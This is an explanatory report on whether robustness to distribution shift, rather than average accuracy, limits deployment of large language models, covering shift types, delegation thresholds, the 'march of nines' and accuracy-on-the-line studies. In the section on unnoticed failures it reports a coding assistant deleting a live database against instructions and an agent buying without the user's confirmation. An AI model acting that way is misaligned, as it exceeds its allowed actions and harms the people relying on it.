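# Does robustness to distribution shift, rather than average accuracy, limit the deployment of large language models?

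## What distribution shift, average accuracy and a binding constraint are

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and report the share that each model gets right. A deployed model, meaning one put to work on real cases, receives inputs that nobody wrote for a benchmark. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions in a model's training or testing and those in its actual use. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not affect the right answer or the ability to find it. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of robustness, rather than a low average score, now keeps organisations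 from using language models more widely. People often use the terms in this dispute loosely.

### Average accuracy

A distribution, in this setting, is a description of which inputs turn up and how often. Write P for the distribution behind a test, and s(x) for the probability that the model handles an input x correctly. (It is a probability because many models give different answers when someone runs the same question twice.) Average accuracy is then the expected rate of success on an input that comes at random from P:

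A(P) = E[s(x)], with x drawn from P.

Evaluators estimate average accuracy by running the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions and calculating the share it gets right, with every question weighted equally. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats these questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions that the test could have contained. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the estimate is 90% with a standard error of just under one percentage point, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

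*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider population of questions. According to NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the wider population has to allow for the choice of questions. The announcement also gives an example of what an average hides. A set of models scored about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each single question, but their success varied more from one question to another.

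An error bar of this kind covers random variation in sampling from P. Deployment traffic comes from another distribution, Q, and the average that matters to a deploying organisation is A(Q), which can differ widely from A(P). Suppose a company tests a customer-service model on two kinds of request, then deploys it and finds that customers write mostly about disputes.

| Kind of request | Model's accuracy | Share of test set | Share of deployment traffic |
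|---|---|---|---|
| Routine billing question | 98% | 80% | 40% |
| Disputed charge | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **92.4%** | **81.2%** |

The model is the same in both columns, and so is its accuracy on each kind of request. Only the weights have moved.

If the company knows the new proportions of routine questions and disputes, it can correct for the change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) defines a model's performance under shift as its expected loss on the target distribution Q. It describes the standard way to estimate this from source data, which is to multiply each case's loss by the ratio of the case's probability under Q to its probability under the source distribution P. Here, applying the same weights to accuracy counts a routine question half as much and a dispute three times as much, which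 lowers the estimate from 92.4% to 81.2%. The method requires overlap between the distributions, so it can't account for a third kind of request that customers send but the test set lacks. It also misses any difference between the distributions that the model's representation of the text does not capture.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) traces the habit of relying on one test score to the time when developers built one model for one task. Accuracy on a test set was informative then, as long as the set represented the real data. But a general-purpose model has a different deployment distribution for each use.

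Some evaluators report a model's weakest performance instead of its average. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group of cases it handles least well. In the example it is 70% in both testing and deployment, because it does not depend on the mix of requests. *Worst-case performance* applies the same idea to whole distributions. An evaluator specifies a set of plausible target distributions and takes the lowest average that the model would have on any of them. If the set contains every possible mix of the two kinds of request, the worst case is a day on which every customer disputes a charge, and worst-case performance is also 70%.

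### Three basic types of shift

A distribution over inputs x and right answers y splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The first describes what people ask, the second describes the right answer to a given question, and either can change.

*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same. A common case is a translation system trained on edited prose and then used on social-media posts full of slang and misspellings. What counts as a good translation of a given post has not changed, but the system's training data contained few such sentences.

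A change in the mix of groups is formally a special case of distribution shift, but it deserves separate treatment because each input may look ordinary. Suppose a company tests an assistant mainly on material from the United States and then offers it in Chile. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), reports that language models have consistently performed better on US datasets than on Chilean ones. If that holds for this assistant, its average accuracy falls as Chilean users join, even though its accuracy for each group stays the same.

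The right answer for the same input can also change. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give the example of "it doesn't run" in their literature review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. The phrase is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. They call this label shift, though the more common name is *concept shift*. A model that sees only those three words cannot be right in both settings, and Hupkes and colleagues note that this makes it unclear what would count as good generalisation. Adding the missing context often solves this problem. If the prompt states that the product is mascara, that information becomes part of the input x and again determines the right answer, so any remaining difficulty is an ordinary shift in the inputs. A wrong answer under concept shift therefore counts as a failure of robustness only if the model had the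 means to find the new answer.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists these causes of distribution shift: biased collection of the training sample, changes in the environment over time, a move to a new domain that describes the same things differently, and the arrival of categories absent from training. Several can occur together, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for a kind of patient the training data barely covered.

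### What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

An input is *in-distribution* when it comes from the same source as some reference data and *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different one. This definition is simple to apply to a classifier trained on one labelled dataset, but much harder to apply to a language model, partly because the reference data are so broad. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes in much of the public web. Even an unusual question may therefore have appeared in the training data.

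Outsiders often cannot check how test data relate to a model's training data, because many developers do not disclose their pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that the shift was "assumed" in a growing share of them, meaning that the experimenters said they were testing generalisation but did not examine how the test data related to the training data.

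Researchers can control distribution shift in a small experiment in a way that nobody can with a commercial model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories that another language model had written, which the researchers expected to contain no spelling mistakes. The model read letter by letter, so a misspelling could not change how the text was divided into units. The researchers then put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. They could therefore treat typos as entirely new to the model and control the size of the shift.

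After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an input as out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is sufficiently unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike the instruction examples. If the model then fails, it has the knowledge but is misreading the instruction, which requires a different remedy from missing knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the data include the model's own attempts, which change as the model changes, so there is no fixed body of text to compare a new input with.

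Using an assistant creates a similar loop, because what it writes affects what the user types next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes this point and adds that for language models the scoring rule is part of the distribution. A model that gets the same questions under a different rule, such as one that penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance, is in a different situation from the one its developers tested.

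Discussions of distribution shift are often confusing because people don't say which data the shift is measured from. Shift from the *training data* affects how likely the model is to fail, while shift from the *test set* affects how well the test score predicts performance in use. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a bank tests a model on formal letters and then uses it on chatty messages. The messages are very different from the test set, but the model was pretrained on an enormous number of chatty messages and may do very well. The opposite happens when test questions have leaked into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model in that position to a student who received the question paper before the exam. The test is then as close to the training data as it can be, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model will do on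 new questions.

### Binding constraints

In this report, to "limit" deployment means to be a binding constraint on it. In mathematical optimisation, a constraint binds if it stops the best available solution from being better. Removing a constraint that has slack would change nothing. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies the idea to poor countries, which have many economic problems, and measures how tightly a constraint binds by the gain in welfare from relaxing it slightly. That gain can be small even for a conspicuous defect. For example, removing very high taxes on foreign borrowing would barely raise growth in an economy where few people want to invest.

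The corresponding *relaxation test* for language models is whether organisations would deploy more if one factor improved and everything else stayed fixed. If they would, that factor is a binding constraint. Fragility that researchers can easily demonstrate is not a binding constraint if the organisations in question would not have used a more robust model either. The same test applies to low average accuracy, high cost and legal risk.

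Several constraints can bind at once. Across a whole economy, better performance on unusual inputs might open some uses while cheaper integration with existing software opens others, so both would count as binding. Constraints can also depend on each other within a single use. If a hospital requires both a regulator's approval and a very low error rate, and has neither, getting only one won't lead it to deploy the model. Hausmann and colleagues discuss such interactions at length, because relaxing one constraint while others remain can bring a smaller gain than expected, or even a loss.

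### When unattended use pays

Accuracy becomes a constraint on deployment through the costs and benefits of a particular task. Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure, and B the net benefit of the next best option, such as having an employee do the work or leaving it undone. If the model succeeds with probability p in deployment and nobody checks its output, its expected value is pV − (1 − p)L. That exceeds B when

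p > (B + L) / (V + L).

The rule follows from the form of utility in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which models workers who can hand tasks to an AI system. Utility is benefit times the chance of success, minus loss times the chance of failure, minus cost. (In the rule, V and B are already net of running costs.) *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a special case. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%.

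A routine payment might have V = 10, L = 990 and B = 0, because it is worth a little when it goes through and is very expensive when it goes to the wrong account. The threshold is then 990/1,000, or 99%. At 98% accuracy the organisation loses 10 units per case on average, and at 99.5% it gains 5. If the model instead puts subject labels on archived emails, the values might be V = 10, L = 1 and B = 0, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. If an existing keyword filter provides a benefit of 6, the threshold rises to 7/11, or about 64%, although mistakes are no more harmful.

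The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with an AI system that is right 65% of the time and a worker who is right 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Doing the task also takes effort, which a worker of middling efficiency counts as a loss of 2.5 and the employer counts at only 0.3 of that. The threshold for unchecked delegation is then 57% for the worker and 72% for the employer. The system's accuracy is above the worker's threshold but below the employer's, so the worker has reason to hand the task over and the employer has reason to object.

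The formula uses the same loss for every failure, which is an important simplification. When some errors are trivial and others ruinous, an organisation has to weight each kind of failure by its own loss, and two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in value.

Within that simplification, p is the accuracy on deployment traffic, A(Q), and it can fall short of the threshold for more than one reason. In the payment task, which has a 99% threshold, suppose that 1% of payments are unusual. The model gets half of those right and 99.2% of the ordinary ones, for an overall accuracy of 98.7%. Eliminating every failure on the unusual payments would raise overall accuracy to about 99.2%, and so would raising accuracy on the ordinary payments to 99.7%. The model might also meet the threshold without any change to the model itself. If the bank could recover enough misdirected money to cut the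 loss from 990 to 490, the threshold would drop to 98%, which the model already exceeds.

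## The view that failures on unusual inputs now limit deployment

In the payment example, the bank could reach its 99% threshold by improving the model on ordinary payments or on unusual ones. Some researchers argue that models have little left to gain on ordinary cases, so only better performance on unusual ones can open many new uses. Different people defend different steps, but the full argument runs as follows:

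1. Benchmarks mostly sample common cases under fixed conditions.
2. Leading models' error on those cases is close to zero.
3. Error on rare or altered cases falls more slowly.
4. Failures on rare or altered cases cost more, or are harder to notice.
5. Those failures therefore decide whether an organisation can let a model work alone.

"Unusual" covers both inputs that seldom occur and familiar tasks in an altered form.

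The claim about benchmarks is easiest to support for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) points out that agent benchmarks usually run each task once in an environment that never changes. In real use, engineers migrate databases, rename fields and update the tools the agent depends on. Even a test that samples real traffic at random contains few unusual cases. If they make up 2% of requests, a 500-question test includes about ten.

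### How rare failures come to dominate

Suppose that 98% of a model's requests are common and 2% are unusual, and that its error rate starts at 5% on the common requests and 30% on the unusual ones. Its developers then reduce the error rate on common requests, first to 0.5% and then to 0.1%. The table shows the results if the error rate on unusual requests stays at 30% and if it falls in proportion.

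| Error on common requests | Average accuracy, unusual error fixed at 30% | Unusual requests' share of failures | Average accuracy, unusual error falling in proportion | Unusual requests' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5% | 11% | 94.5% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 98.9% | 55% | 99.45% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 86% | 99.89% | 11% |

If the error rate on unusual requests stays fixed while the error rate on ordinary requests falls, average accuracy keeps rising, and unusual requests grow from a small share of the failures to nearly all of them. If both error rates fall in proportion, that share stays the same.

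In general, if w is the unusual share of traffic, r the error rate on unusual requests and c the error rate on common ones, then

unusual share of failures = wr / (wr + (1 − w)c).

For a given w, the share of failures that come from unusual requests depends only on the ratio of r to c. Unusual requests cause most of the failures once r/c exceeds (1 − w)/w, which is 49 here. With r fixed, the ratio rises from 6 to 60 and then 300. The share can rise even if r also falls. If r halves to 15% while c falls tenfold to 0.5%, the share still rises from 11% to 38%. But r must fall proportionally more slowly than c, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that unusual cases improve more slowly.

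Unusual inputs can cause most of a model's failures without limiting its deployment. Suppose 2% of requests are unusual, and the model fails on 30% of those and 0.1% of common requests. It is then 99.3% accurate, which is enough for a use that requires 99%, even though unusual requests cause 86% of its failures. If the use requires 99.5%, improving on common requests cannot be enough, because even perfect performance on them would raise average accuracy only to 99.4%. Reducing the error rate on unusual requests from 30% to 20% would meet the requirement. The argument therefore applies most clearly to uses that require more accuracy than improvement on common requests can provide.

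Unusual failures can matter more when they are more harmful, even before their share grows. If each does ten times as much harm as a common failure, they account for 55% of the harm in the table's first row, although they are only 11% of the failures. But if both error rates then fall by the same proportion, total harm does too, so ordinary progress reduces the problem without special attention to unusual cases.

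### Whether error on common cases is close to zero

The evidence for this premise comes largely from *benchmark saturation*, which occurs when leading models score so close to a test's maximum that it no longer separates them. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

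SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, stopped being useful for different reasons. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (2026), OpenAI judged in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These cases show how quickly an average score can stop being informative. They are weaker evidence that models rarely fail at ordinary work, because few people ask a deployed assistant anything like a Tier 4 problem. Leaked questions can also inflate a score, and marking errors can lower it. Marking errors matter more as scores rise, because they can account for much of the remaining failure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found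 errors in the other 24.

The premise is plausible for narrow tasks that developers have trained models on heavily. It does not hold for work in general, because some benchmarks built from real professional work are still far from saturated.

### Why unusual cases might improve more slowly

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks, which underlie language models, generalise well to examples like those in their training but poorly beyond them. *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001) illustrates this with a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, the network outputs 1110, because it was never trained to produce a 1 in the last place. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number. In a June 2025 essay, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus applied the same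 criticism to current language models.

If Marcus is right, more training on common cases will do little for inputs outside them. It is hard to know which inputs those are. Odd numbers were plainly outside that small network's training data, but the boundary is much less clear for a language model. The copying example shows how a network can miss a simple rule, but not how often a deployed language model meets such a case.

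Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives a different reason for uneven performance in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). He says AI companies concentrate reinforcement learning on commercially valuable tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Models become very good at those tasks and remain rough elsewhere: "If you are outside the data distribution, you struggle." Karpathy thinks the models' chess improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at OpenAI added a large amount of chess data, not just because GPT-4 was generally more capable.

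His favourite example of the resulting unevenness is asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A leading model may recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. Yet the same model can reorganise 100,000 lines of code. An older example was miscounting the letters in "strawberry", an error developers have since fixed.

Marcus and Karpathy therefore disagree about how permanent the problem is. Marcus attributes it to how neural networks learn, while Karpathy attributes it largely to what companies choose to train on. For example, Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle to making models write less bloated and awkward code, and says the labs "just haven't done it yet". If Karpathy is right, models should improve on unusual cases that matter commercially once someone collects examples or builds a way to check the answers, but they would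 still lag on cases that nobody has thought of.

The mixture argument requires a measured rate of improvement, which neither explanation provides. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases, but their overall measure also includes inconsistency on unchanged tasks. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed.

### Why a few failures can rule out unattended use

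Rabanser and colleagues argue that how much the remaining failures limit deployment depends on how closely people supervise the system. A programmer who uses a coding assistant can reject a bad suggestion before it takes effect, and they think this explains why these assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. When a customer-service system issues a refund by itself, nobody can catch an error before it affects the customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

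Two agents can have the same average accuracy while one always fails on the same identifiable tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. An organisation can keep the first agent away from the tasks it gets wrong, but it can't do this with the second, because its failures are unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and that harder benchmarks will keep exposing failures as models improve.

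The Princeton argument is about reliability, which is broader than robustness. An agent that fails at random on ordinary requests is as unsuitable for unattended work as one that fails on unusual requests. The argument therefore supports the claim that average accuracy is not enough, but only partly supports the claim that failures on unusual inputs limit deployment.

Failures on unusual inputs are especially likely to go unnoticed. Karpathy describes an app in which customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The coding agent matched purchases to accounts by email address. A quick test using the same address for both would find nothing wrong, but a customer who used different addresses could pay and receive no credits.

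Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar problem in maintenance work. An assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, though no single component appears to have failed. They draw on the methods engineers use for other machinery, and write that average benchmark accuracy "only measures system capability". In their view, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and evidence from within that range. If the document collection or the tools change, the old evidence may no longer apply.

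Public incidents show how much damage a single failure can do. Rabanser and colleagues list a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither brief account identifies an unusual input as the cause. Such reports also omit how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but not to estimate failure rates.

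### The comparison with self-driving cars

Karpathy set out the best-known version of the argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself in 1986, and around 2014 Karpathy took a seemingly perfect ride in a car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. He expected a finished product soon, but in 2025 he still considered the problem far from solved. He attributed this to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and he said "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

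Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of progress. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, though both steps take the same amount of work. In the earlier example, if the error rate on unusual requests stays at 30%, the model can reach 99% accuracy but not 99.9%. To reach 99.9%, it would have to reduce that error rate to 5%, even if it handled every common request correctly.

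However, constant work per nine doesn't mean constant time, because a company that doubled its effort would get through the same steps in half the time. The march of nines also describes the overall failure rate, not which inputs cause the failures. Karpathy links failures to unusual inputs separately, based on his experience that contact with the real world reveals "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching".

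The comparison with cars applies best where mistakes do serious harm. Patel raised the common objection that cars are a special case because human drivers set a high standard, making about one mistake every 400,000 miles or seven years. Karpathy replied that production software can require an equally high standard, since one error may expose the personal data of millions of people. The standard is harder to meet when a company runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each make one ruinous mistake in seven years of continuous work, the company suffers one about every two and a half days. Karpathy excluded casual programming from the comparison because a bug in a personal project usually does little harm.

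Patel also pointed out several differences:

- **General knowledge.** Self-driving teams spent years building perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic to one side. Language models already have much of this, so moving one to a new field might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that so much came for free and said that models still had many gaps.
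- **Speed of response.** A car must react almost at once, which limits the size of the model it can use. Most office work allows more time. Karpathy largely agreed, but expected some limits on speed when companies serve models on a very large scale.
- **Cost of expansion.** Another copy of a language model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed, and expected much faster adoption in purely digital work.

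The difference in cost also weakens the comparison as evidence about robustness. Karpathy attributed Waymo's small fleet mainly to poor economics, and to a lesser extent to law, insurance and public attitudes. If those factors held back driverless cars, rare failures can't explain the whole delay. He also suspected that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

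Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed soon after the interview. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. By April 2026 Karpathy said that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the newest models' code, and that he trusted them more and more. He still thought people had to stay involved because the models' performance was so uneven. This rapid change suggests that some digital tasks can gain nines of reliability much faster than driving did.

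Failures under unusual conditions have since led a regulator to restrict self-driving cars already in use. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

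Waymo had known about the weakness for months. In May it paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars responded to construction zones, and the department said that the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier corrective measures. This fits Karpathy's description of pockets that are slow to patch. The order also comes close to a relaxation test, because the department will let Waymo return once it shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

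Despite the constraint, Waymo kept its service running on surface streets, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it was operating in 15 US cities. The company could give up freeways because a map shows where they are. An organisation could restrict a language model in a similar way, but there is no equivalent map of unusual requests, and the two email addresses in Karpathy's app would have looked ordinary.

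## The view that robustness improves along with average accuracy

The argument from rare failures requires error to fall more slowly on unusual inputs than on common ones. A rival view holds that robustness is not a separate problem. In many experiments, a model's performance on ordinary inputs predicts its performance on changed inputs so closely that developers who improve the first also improve the second. The evidence is strongest for image recognition, where researchers have compared thousands of models.

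### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures from one source. They tested each classifier on new pictures from the same source, to measure its ordinary accuracy, and on pictures from a different source, to measure its shifted accuracy. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, with a point for each model. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures.

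On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line, whereas they would have scattered if the shift affected each model differently. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight line accounts for.

| Training pictures | Shifted test pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | A new test set from nearly the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
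| ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection | A new test set from nearly the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

The models were less accurate on the shifted pictures, but their accuracy there was predictable from their accuracy on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, the same linear relationship between the two accuracies held when networks varied in size, training time or amount of training data.

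The graphs use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy a into Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 99% becomes 2.33 and 99.9% becomes 3.09. This spreads out the region near 100%, where an ordinary graph would squeeze the best models together. On this scale the relationship is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + offset.

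Miller and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise. Two classes of input form round clouds in a space with d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A classifier divides them with a flat boundary at right angles to a direction θ, which has length 1, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift then multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and pushes the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The probit of the new accuracy is

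(α/γ) × (probit of the old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers but shrinks roughly as 1/√d, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. All the classifiers therefore fall near one line. This reasoning fails if an attacker chooses Δ to hurt a particular model. It also doesn't explain why the lines in real data are offset.

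When a shift follows a line of this kind, the best model on the ordinary test is also the best under the shift, so an organisation can choose a model by its average accuracy. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which many techniques for increasing robustness did no better than ordinary training on several natural shifts.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted inputs by moving up the line or by rising above it. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only the second kind of improvement:

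effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the model's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 78% for models with an ordinary accuracy of 90%. A model that scores 90% on ordinary inputs and 85% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of seven points. Another model scores 99% and 96.6%, exactly as the line predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, yet it makes far fewer mistakes on the shifted inputs, and most organisations would prefer it. So the view that robustness improves along with average accuracy requires the line to hold for the shifts that matter in use, and developers to keep raising ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't require any model to have high effective robustness.

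Pretraining on other data sometimes lifts models above the line that relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. For photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife pictures. For satellite images, the same pretraining moved models along the existing line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps a model handle varied camera angles, which is little help with satellite images because they are all taken from straight above. This matters for language models because their pretraining is much broader.

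### Where the line breaks down

The clearest exception in the original study is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. The shifted images come from a hospital outside the training data, with different staining and imaging methods. Models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the shifted images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an R² of only 0.26 for this dataset. A hospital that chose a model by its ordinary accuracy would have learned almost nothing about how the model would perform there.

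Some artificial changes to pictures also break the pattern. Fog preserves it, but adding random noise independently to each pixel reduces R² to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. They say researchers should not work only on ordinary accuracy.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the relationship. They made the region in a satellite image a misleading clue to what the image showed, and corrupted about half the training labels. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The correlation stayed positive when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. In a simulation with wrong labels, a larger training set raised ordinary accuracy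 but lowered shifted accuracy. For language models, this is mainly a warning about long fine-tuning on small, badly labelled datasets.

A linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also hide groups of inputs on which better models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a shifted test set for such groups. On chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. The program also found a negative correlation on about half of a test set of online comments, which older language models such as BERT and GPT-2 had classified as toxic or not.

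Because the program searches for this pattern, its results establish that such subsets exist but not how often their contents turn up in deployment. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation, so the subsets are not just flukes. Teney, Lin and colleagues had already reported negative correlations on several real datasets in 2023. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that the benchmarks are at fault because many leave out the most harmful shifts in misleading clues. If so, the line partly reflects which shifts researchers happened to test.

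### Evidence from language models

Few studies have tested this directly on language models. The image studies compare many models trained on the same data, whereas leading language models are trained on different and mostly secret data. In an encouraging early result, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned from different base models fell on a single line in question answering, and suggests that this was because their pretraining data were very similar.

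The largest comparable study measures loss instead of accuracy. A model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the right text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of language models and found that loss on benchmark questions follows from loss on general text according to

benchmark loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

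K and κ describe the shape of the curve, while E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model could reach with its pretraining data. Changing the pretraining data moved a model to a new curve, but changing its size or training settings did not, and even a very different architecture had little effect.

This supports the view that robustness improves with general progress, but because E₂ is a floor, a model could keep improving on general text and still stall on the benchmark until its developers changed the data. That fits Karpathy's account, in which models stay weak wherever companies haven't collected examples. The study is limited as evidence about today's systems because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the study had no matched pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets.

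Other work treats the link between average accuracy and robustness as established. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of ordinary performance before comparing results on different shifted tests, because models that do better on one usually do better on the other. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that ordinary loss predicts out-of-distribution performance better than the geometry of a model's internal representations does.

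Experiments that deliberately alter inputs mostly find that stronger models handle the changes better. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests computer-using agents in an online shop that steers them away from the best purchase. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 90.0% when it reasoned at length. With more reasoning, the older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to about 50% and then stopped improving. All of the models still did worse than on the same decisions without the steering.

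Increasing model size improves robustness less consistently. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) interferes with a model's output as it writes and measures the share of previously solved problems that it still gets right. On school mathematics, this share was 6% for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model, 93% at 32 billion parameters and 85% at 72 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy collapsed at every size, apparently because of the answer format. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupts the reasoning steps that a model has to continue from. Even small models could ignore superfluous steps, but wrong unit conversions still caused errors in the largest. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), robustness to a user who claims authority did not rise steadily with size either.

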